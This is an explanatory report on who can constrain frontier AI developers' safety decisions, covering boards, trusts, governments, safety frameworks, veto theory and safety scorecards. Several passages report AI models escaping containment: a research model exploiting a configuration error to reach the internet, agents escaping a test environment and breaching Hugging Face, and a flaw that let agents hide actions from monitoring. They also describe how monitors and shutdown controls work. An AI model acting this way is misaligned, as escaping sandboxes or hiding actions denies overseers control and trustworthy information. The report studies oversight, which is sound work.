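# Who and what actually constrains a frontier AI developer's safety decisions

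## What a safety decision is and what can constrain it

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the best known. Their leaders decide whether to train a new model, whether their own staff may use it, who outside the company gets it and when to withdraw it. Directors, shareholders, employees, cloud providers, judges, government departments and outside evaluators also claim a say, but only some of them can get their way when the leaders disagree with them. Outsiders often struggle to tell which ones, because a committee that can block a release may have much the same title as one that only advises on it.

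### The decisions

A safety decision is a choice to start, continue, stop, use, release, restrict or withhold a model, or to change the rules for such choices. For example, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It resumed internal use of those models the same day, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Internal use is a separate decision from release because a developer may already be using a model to write code before any customer has access to it.

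Anthropic withdrew two released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June and brought them back on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A developer can also release a model to only some people. The US government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

When OpenAI resumed training in October, it changed its rules for all frontier models, not just one, by barring internet access during their training. A developer's most important rules are usually in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A company that rewrites its framework changes every later decision that refers to it.

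Each of these choices has a decision owner, the person or body that must approve it before it takes effect. The owner might be a research manager for a pause in a single training run, the chief executive for a major release, or the board for a new framework.

### Who does what in a company

Shareholders own the company and vote for its directors. The directors, acting together as the board, have the legal authority to manage the business, which they use mainly to appoint, supervise and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive runs the company day to day. Staff build, test and operate the models, and normally have no vote. Information passes up from staff through executives to the board, so engineers learn first that a model has misbehaved, and directors depend largely on what executives tell them.

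A company can issue classes of shares with different voting rights, so someone can control it without owning most of it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes a single share, for a company of the co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits.

Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legally enforceable duties of care and loyalty. In an ordinary corporation in Delaware, whose law governs both OpenAI's business and Anthropic, those duties ultimately serve the shareholders' financial interest. So a board that keeps a profitable model off the market must be able to defend the choice as good for shareholders over some period of time. Both companies have adopted a legal form that loosens this duty, and a charity also controls OpenAI's business.

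In a charity-controlled company, a nonprofit chooses the directors of a business. The charity has no shareholders and must use its assets for its stated mission. In the United States, a state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, supervises whether it does. At OpenAI, the charity is the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. It does so through special voting rights. Its shareholding alone would not be enough, since it held 26% when the structure took effect in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%.

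A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. This duty is loose. According to Practical Law, a reference service for lawyers, the public benefit has no priority over the directors' other obligations. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors satisfy the duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

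Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance, even if the company's conduct harms them. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can do so. In a listed company, the threshold is $2 million of shares if that is less than 2%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion, so a 2% stake was then worth about $10 billion. If Anthropic completes the Nasdaq listing for which it filed in October 2026, $2 million of its shares will be enough to sue.

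The first ruling on the duties of such directors came only in July 2026, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). A privately held public benefit corporation raised money it needed from two existing investors, on terms that would eventually lift their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal, arguing mainly that it had not properly checked the market for a better one. The judge dismissed the case. Directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available, but he held that this duty does not bind directors who have other interests to weigh. He left open whether courts should examine such a sale more strictly than an everyday business decision.

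Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose should have significant protection. They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that also works on Anthropic's share offering. The case concerned a financing, but the same section of the statute would also cover decisions about a dangerous product. It would protect a board that gives up revenue to hold a model back, as well as one that releases the model because it judges the benefit worth the risk. Public benefit status therefore allows caution but requires very little of it.

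### Five ways to constrain

A constraint is a person, institution or asset that can change a safety decision against the decision owner's wishes, or attach severe consequences to it. A developer may stop voluntarily without facing a constraint. For example, OpenAI called its September pause itself, so the pause alone is not evidence that anyone could have forced it.

The most direct way to constrain a safety decision is to refuse consent that it requires. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a release. If a release requires approval, inaction blocks it, but a power to halt matters only if its holder knows enough to use it and does so in time.

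Someone who cannot block a decision may still be able to remove the person who makes it, usually in several steps. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company, has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But it can elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. To reverse a release, the trust would have to replace directors, the new directors would have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and he or his successor would have to recall the model. Each step takes time and can fail. OpenAI's board, for example, dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 but took him back within days.

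Others can also constrain a developer by withholding things it needs. Staff can leave, as most of OpenAI's threatened to do that same week. Investors can attach conditions to their money, and a large customer can take its business away, a threat Anthropic faced in its dispute with the Pentagon. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for chips and data centres, and the big cloud providers among them also sell competing AI models.

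Governments can withhold licences. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June followed an order from the US Commerce Department under its export-control powers, and the department dropped its licence requirement only after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, as The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. A licence could also be classed as a required consent, but in practice it differs because the government can use it to bargain for something else.

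The same episode involved a legal order, which is backed by the fourth way, a penalty. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the government's concern. It barred access only by foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that night, which went well beyond the order's terms. The company complied within hours, without first being fined or taken to court. The government had not published the order, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

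The last way is persuasion, which fits the definition badly because it gives the developer a reason to act but leaves the choice with the developer. For example, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate the safety of AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

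An argument that changes the decision owner's mind is not strictly a constraint, because the owner then wants the resulting decision. But an argument can lead to a constraint if it persuades someone who can do more than argue, such as a director who can refuse consent, an engineer who can resign, or an official who can issue an order. Requests from such officials fall somewhere between argument and constraint. The US government only asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, but that request is hard to treat as mere advice when the same government took a rival's models offline that summer.

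### When an asset constrains

Chips, contracts and charters constrain a decision owner only if somebody else controls them. A chief executive whose company owned its data centres without debt could leave them idle for a month and answer only to the board. Anthropic, by contrast, has compute commitments, which are contracts that oblige it to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) lists one of at least $110 billion to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and another of up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on terms that run into 2029.

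Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place. Many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed, but its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models. If a suspension like June's, which lasted just under three weeks, happened with all the capacity in place, Anthropic would still owe SpaceXAI nearly $2 billion for the period, though it could use some of the idle capacity for other work, such as research.

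A charter likewise binds the decision owner to the extent that somebody else can enforce it and the decision owner cannot get it amended. When OpenAI's restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the Group's board, though OpenAI planned to have a second Foundation director leave the Group's board within a year. The power to remove the Group's directors therefore lay largely with people who would have had to use it on themselves or their colleagues.

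Whoever owns a business can overrule even a truly separate body with formal authority over it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, as Fortune (2026) recounts, the board announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts, divestments by US states and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever, which still owned the business, overrode the directors and gave the licensee the permanent right to sell in Israel and Israeli-controlled territories. This left the board further from its goal than before it acted.

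### Which way a constraint pushes

Many constraints push a developer to move faster. Fixed computing bills make delay expensive, and public shareholders may make it more so. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), ABC News expects the pressure for profits after Anthropic's listing to test the company's founding commitment. Rivals have no vote in a developer's decisions and no contract with it, but they can take its customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. He is a commentator who thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, so another reader might put the point more gently, but the commercial pressure would be the same.

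An account of a constraint needs to include its direction as well as its strength, because the same person or body can push a developer toward more caution or less. Engineers who would resign over a reckless release might also resign over a shutdown that wiped out the value of their shares. A board majority can dismiss a chief executive for moving too fast or too slowly. A government can order a model off the market and, at another time, press a developer to loosen its restrictions.

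## Who signs, and how to tell a constraint from a supporting tool

Safety frameworks identify who makes the decision on a release, some more precisely than others. They also identify the staff who advise on the decision and, in some cases, the people who can reverse it.

### Who decides at five companies

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions |
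| Anthropic | Staff, in Risk Reports that outsiders sometimes review | The chief executive and other executives | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust only by changing the directors |
| Google DeepMind | Safety staff, in a written safety argument | A governance body inside Google | The management and board of Alphabet, its parent |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other departments | A leadership team under Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
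| xAI | Staff responsible for particular risks | Management under Elon Musk | Musk |

The OpenAI row is based on the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI also wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements. Under that framework, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees the largest risks in the European Union.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and relies on Risk Reports, in which the company explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These rights help the trust find out about a problem but do not give it a vote on a release.

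For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table follows the frameworks current in December 2025, when METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All five companies in the table had set conditions for halting a deployment, and all except xAI had also set conditions for halting development. All twelve policies allowed for revisions, so these roles can change.

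### When one shareholder controls the company

Zuckerberg is Meta's chair and chief executive, and his ten-vote shares give him a majority of the votes. Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. Directors at either company who blocked a release that the controlling shareholder wanted would depend on his votes to keep their seats. They still owe duties to the other shareholders, who can sue, but stopping a launch that way would be slow.

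In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). A controlling founder can order such a delay without persuading the board. But, as with OpenAI's September pause, there is no evidence that anyone could have forced him to delay the model or to keep to the delay.

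Founder control also weakens the pressure to move faster. Investors who wanted the Muse model on sale sooner could complain or sell their shares, but they could not outvote the founder. The safety of a founder-controlled company's models therefore depends more than usual on one person's judgement.

### Four questions

A supporting tool is a test, monitor, document or procedure that informs or carries out a decision but cannot compel one. Four questions help distinguish it from a constraint.

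1. Can it change the decision when the decision owner disagrees?
2. Can the owner remove or rewrite it, and if so, how fast and at what cost?
3. Does whoever holds the power learn of the problem in time?
4. Has anyone used or tested that power?

If the answer to the question about disagreement is no, the mechanism is a supporting tool, however good it is. The other answers show how effective a constraint is in practice.

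A reader can answer the question about disagreement by imagining that the chief executive wants to release a model and the body objects, then working out what happens under the company's rules. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that control requires the ability to prevent or interrupt an action while the outcome can still change, so a power to warn, audit or recommend is not enough. It also requires the person with that ability to answer for failing to use it. This second requirement has more to do with a director's willingness to vote no than with her power to do so.

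A company can most easily remove a check that is part of its own staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, a company normally needs no outsider's consent to reorganise its staff, whereas it cannot repeal a statute. The main deterrents to reorganising are bad publicity and resignations.

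The time available to constrain a decision depends on whether the decision can be reversed. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A board that can only overturn decisions after they are made therefore has no useful power over such a release once the weights are available to download.

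A stop authority is a recognised power to halt a training run, a deployment or a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues call one that has never been used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They would accept either a drill under independent observation or an admission that no stop has yet taken place. They argue largely by analogy with other industries and have no data on how often untried powers fail. Still, an untried power may have practical defects that its holder has had no reason to discover, such as not knowing whom to call.

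### One evaluation at OpenAI, link by link

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that may be good at cyberattacks, and its chief executive wants to release it. Under the Preparedness Framework, staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. They give it the best available supporting software, so that the results come close to what a determined attacker could achieve. OpenAI has decided in advance what score on each test suggests that the model may have crossed a capability threshold.

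OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if, for example, it can automate a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, and it must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

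Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report, and the group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A second report describes the planned safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing or propose stricter conditions. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

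Removing one link at a time shows which of them have power over the outcome.

Without the evaluation, everyone keeps the same powers but knows less. The advisory group could still ask for a deeper study, and the chief executive could still refuse to release the model. But they would have less reason to, so the release would probably go ahead. So a missing or misleading test can change the outcome, even though a test cannot overrule anyone.

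Without the threshold, the advisory group would still receive the score, but its members would have to argue about what it meant. They already do this to some extent because, under the framework, scores are indications and members are meant to weigh all the evidence. Losing the consequence attached to the threshold would matter more, especially the halt in development at the Critical level. Even that halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the company decides what it must do to resume development.

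This came up with Astra, which OpenAI designated as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the first model to reach that level (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes both the designation and the safeguards). Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The 2025 text had said that OpenAI expected to revise it before any model became Critical, so the timing alone is not a sign of bad faith. But a rule that a developer can revise just as it starts to apply depends on the developer's restraint.

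The chief executive could reach the same decision if the advisory group did not exist. The framework explicitly allows the leadership to decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* points out that the framework does not name them. The group does leave a record, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, so an override, meaning a decision that sets aside an objection or a stop, could become known and embarrass the company. That risk gives the leadership a reason not to ignore the group, but how strong a reason is unknown.

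The chief executive decides whether to release the model, though the board can order a release without the chief executive's approval. The advisory group can neither force nor prevent a release.

Without the board, the chief executive's decision would be final inside the company. The board is therefore the only constraint in the chain. It can overturn a decision and also "mandate a revised course of action". If OpenAI abolished only the committee, the board would keep this power, but no directors would have the job of looking for reasons to use it.

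The strength of this constraint depends on the other three questions. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and Altman left it around that time. The committee's legal standing now comes from OpenAI's restructuring and the terms that two state attorneys general secured, so the chief executive cannot abolish it, though he could abolish the advisory group.

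OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development. But it says only that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The wording leaves open whether either body sees a particular decision before it takes effect.

The committee also has the power to delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with its concerns, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. By the time of that article, the committee had reviewed the safety of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The review shows that the committee is active, but since it ended in a release, it doesn't show whether the members could have stopped one.

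### Monitors, safety cases and frameworks

Monitoring software does best on timing. OpenAI replayed the records of the July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The live incident that led OpenAI to stop training in September is better evidence, because OpenAI ran the replay itself on an incident it already understood. In the September incident, the system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

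OpenAI can also act on such an alert quickly. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, describes a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But the company chooses who may give that order. Even if an automatic shutdown halted a run before any executive had heard of the problem, an executive who disagreed could restart it.

The company also decides what to monitor. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated the model. The new system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so the company will always have a commercial reason to use it less.

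Part of that system comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Small programs called activation probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity that may signal trouble. They are valuable evidence because they could reveal something the model's written reasoning leaves out. But as with any other test, someone has to decide how strong a signal justifies a stop, and at OpenAI the company makes that decision itself.

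A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one. Its section on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report lists among its limitations that this claim could be wrong. A critic can therefore challenge a particular step in the argument, which is harder when a developer says only that a model passed its tests.

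Who judges a safety argument matters more than how well the company writes it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Those third parties could then stop a release by rejecting the argument for it. At present, Anthropic both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough to go ahead, although outside reviewers may criticise it in public.

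Written frameworks come closest to being constraints because some have legal force. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its published commitments may face state enforcement as well as public criticism.

But the developer writes the promise, and the one that binds it may not be the one the public knows best. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the California law and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which can go further than the law requires. Anthropic also has a compliance framework for the California law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that the compliance framework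 is weaker and has no binding provisions on the internal use of models. If he is right, Anthropic could comply fully with that framework while using a dangerous model for its own research.

Companies can also rewrite these documents quickly. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. At OpenAI, a material change to the legal framework goes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and the company must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. That procedure makes it difficult to weaken the framework unnoticed, but it includes no stated requirement that either body consent.

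The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

A supporting tool becomes a constraint when someone other than the developer controls the threshold and the result binds the developer. Stock exchanges, one of Rosenbacke and colleagues' comparisons, halt trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance. A trader who disagrees with the halt can't change the level or keep trading. A cyberattack test would work the same way if a regulator set the maximum score and the developer could not release a model that exceeded it.

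Neither condition is enough on its own. A developer may still release a model after an outside laboratory announces that the model has crossed the laboratory's threshold, and a developer that binds itself to its own threshold can later change it.

### Vetoes that nobody uses

One objection to the four questions is that a veto may work without being used. A chief executive who expects the board to reject a risky release may not propose it. The record would then show no vetoes, and an observer who checked whether the power had been used or tested would wrongly conclude that the board was weak.

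The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this effect in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937) as the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust their actions to how they expect someone with power over them to react. This influence is real but hard to observe, because its main effect is that people don't make certain proposals.

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) offers a way to work out when anticipation should matter. It defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The status quo is generally harder to change when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. But adding a veto player whose preferences fall within the range of the existing ones makes no difference, because any change the others agree on will also suit the new one.

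Suppose a release can range from 0, no release, to 10, unrestricted access for everyone. The chief executive wants 9 and a board committee wants 3. Each prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal, and there can be no release without the committee's consent. No release is 3 points from the committee's ideal, so the committee will accept anything up to 6. A chief executive who knows this will propose slightly less than 6, and the committee will approve it. The committee's power to veto has reduced the release by about a third, even though the committee never used it.

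If the committee's ideal is 5 instead, it will accept even an unrestricted release over none. The chief executive then gets the full 9, although the committee would have preferred something much more cautious. The committee does better if it can also propose its own terms. With an ideal of 3, it could offer exactly 3, which the chief executive would still prefer to nothing. The OpenAI board's power to mandate a revised course of action is valuable because it lets the board do more than approve or reject a proposal.

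Now suppose that the committee can only reverse a release after the launch, and that the embarrassment and lost customers from doing so would be as bad for it as moving 2 points away from its ideal. A committee with an ideal of 3 would then tolerate anything up to 8. OpenAI's board is in roughly this position under the text of the Preparedness Framework, which lets a release proceed on the chief executive's decision unless the board steps in. The board is not a veto player over a release under Tsebelis's definition, because the release does not need its agreement.

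The effect of a veto also depends on the status quo. A committee that must consent to a launch can delay it, but if its consent were also necessary to withdraw a model already on sale, it could keep that model in use. A veto over changes to a safety framework preserves the existing framework, whether it is weak or strong.

An unused veto should count as a constraint if its holder wants something different from the decision owner and the owner expects the holder to use it. The best evidence is in earlier drafts, such as a release plan that an executive narrowed before a board meeting because the directors were likely to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a related measure, the number of decisions that changed after a challenge and before anyone needed to order a stop. Without evidence of this kind, a record with no vetoes could mean either that decision owners changed their plans to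 avoid one or that the committee approves whatever it is given.

### When evidence is enough

Another objection is that evidence can change a decision even when nobody can force the developer to act on it. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company says it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Both companies profit from releasing models, so their decisions to hold them back would be hard to explain if tests and monitors had no influence.

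Commercial and political pressure may have contributed to these decisions, so they don't show the effect of evidence alone. But they make it likely that good tests prevent some releases that no formal constraint would have stopped. A developer whose leaders want to know the truth may gain more from a better evaluation than from another committee.

Problems arise when the leaders read the evidence differently or have strong reasons to discount it. A test result does not oblige them to keep a pause in place after a rival launches a better model. But if they needed a board's consent to end the pause, the board could insist on seeing the safeguards first.

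## How analysts have mapped the constraints on AI companies

Several groups of researchers have listed the people and bodies that influence AI companies, or graded the companies' safety arrangements. Most wanted to find possible improvements or compare companies, so they seldom asked who would win if a chief executive and an objector disagreed. Their work still contains useful evidence on that question.

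### Nine kinds of actor

Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, sorted the people and groups that can affect an AI company into nine types. Three are inside the corporation (managers, workers and investors) and six are outside it (business partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments). Cihon, Schuett and Baum drew on news reports and earlier research, and they say their cases are partly a convenience sample, meaning examples that were easy to find. They refer to three of these cases throughout the survey.

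Project Maven, a US Defense Department project, used AI to classify the contents of drone video. In 2018 somebody, probably a Google worker, told the technology site Gizmodo that Google was taking part. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, the press covered their protest, and Google's management announced that it would leave the project. Cihon and colleagues conclude that workers and the media can be particularly effective together. A leak makes it easier for other workers to speak, because none of them has to make the matter public, and an open letter then turns their concern into a specific demand.

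Other letters in the survey make this conclusion less certain. Over 1,000 Google employees opposed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Google later ended it. But when about 6,000 Amazon employees asked their company to stop using AI for oil extraction, and a shareholder resolution made the same argument, Amazon carried on. Microsoft also kept its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract after staff objected. The number of signatures did not decide the outcome. How hard the signatories were to replace may have mattered more, since the survey attributes much of AI workers' power to a shortage of talent. But it does not compare the companies on this point, or on how much each stood to lose by giving in.

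The second case is OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI was worried about harmful uses, so it released the model in stages and reviewed the effects of each before deciding on the next. The Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, nonprofits and other bodies, then held discussions about publishing risky research and advised Salesforce on releasing its own language model. This is an example of cooperation more than pressure, because OpenAI chose to be cautious and nobody had to overrule it.

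The facial recognition case involved the most actors. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) campaigned against Amazon's sales of the technology to governments, using research on biases in the software. Hundreds of Amazon employees signed a letter against sales to the police. Shareholders proposed resolutions in 2019 and 2020. Amazon tried to keep them from a vote, but the US securities regulator stopped it. Both resolutions failed, and the ACLU reported that its campaign had failed too. Then, in 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd and protests spread across the country, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling facial recognition to the police one after another.

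Cihon and colleagues suggest that the earlier campaign and research may have laid the groundwork. They also accept that each company might have changed its policy without the others' example. At the start of 2020, the ACLU, the employees and the shareholders would have looked powerless. Joint pressure can evidently build for years without visible results, but this case doesn't show how much each group contributed or whether the protests alone would have been enough.

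The survey distinguishes power from influence only in places, most clearly for investors, who can in principle replace a board but rarely do. Activist investors ran 205 campaigns in 2019 and won only 76 board seats. Elsewhere, the survey lists governments, which can compel a company, alongside nonprofits, which can only appeal to it, and leaves ranking these opportunities to later research. Because it focuses on ways to serve the public interest, it gives less coverage to people who press a company to take more risk.

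A list of methods is even longer than a list of actors. Someone who wants to influence a frontier developer can join it, build tools for it, collaborate on its research, try to convince its staff or change what society expects of developers. Others can invest in the company, supply it, buy from it, compete with it, insure it or train its future employees. They can also sue it, regulate it or write standards that later become law.

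Such a catalogue helps people choose a career or plan a campaign, but the methods it lists vary greatly in strength. A chip supplier with no real competitor could halt a developer's expansion by refusing to sell, while a researcher who invents a better monitoring tool depends on the developer to install it. Insurers fall between the two. They have made customers adopt cybersecurity rules as a condition of cover, and Cihon and colleagues think they could do the same for AI, except for risks too new to price or too extreme to pay for.

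### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined a narrower subject, the companies' own safety frameworks. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did the work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

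The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. A company could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that its framework did not mention the practice. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher made the initial scores for governance, another scored the other three groups, and two more checked the results for consistency. They published their reasons and the passages they relied on for all 780 combinations of company and criterion.

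In the 2026 revision, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between that hypothetical company and the median is widest in governance, where the scores are 75% and 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banking or aviation but have not done so, while good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

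Three of the governance criteria concern bodies that might restrain or at least check on an executive. The table gives the scores for the five developers compared earlier and for Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

| Company | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
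| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 25% | 90% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal auditors, who are employees who check whether a company's risk controls work but do not run those controls. External audits were more common but often narrow. For example, Anthropic promised that outsiders would review roughly once a year whether it had followed its procedures, but they would not have to judge whether those procedures kept people safe.

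Two caveats apply to these figures. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. They also scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The scoring gives credit both for power over decisions and for influence on them. OpenAI received 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations, and 90% for its board committee, which belongs to a board that can reverse the chief executive's decisions. The researchers scored the two under separate criteria, so a careful reader can tell them apart, but both scores count toward the same governance total. A company could therefore raise its total by adding advisers whom its chief executive was free to ignore.

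### Company scorecards

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grade companies on a range of safety practices beyond their frameworks. The latest edition of the index, published in July 2026, uses 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

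Only four of the 37 indicators concern governance and accountability, while ten concern information sharing. A company can therefore improve much of its record by publishing more, which helps outsiders argue with it but doesn't give them a say in its decisions. Anthropic earned a B for governance and OpenAI a C.

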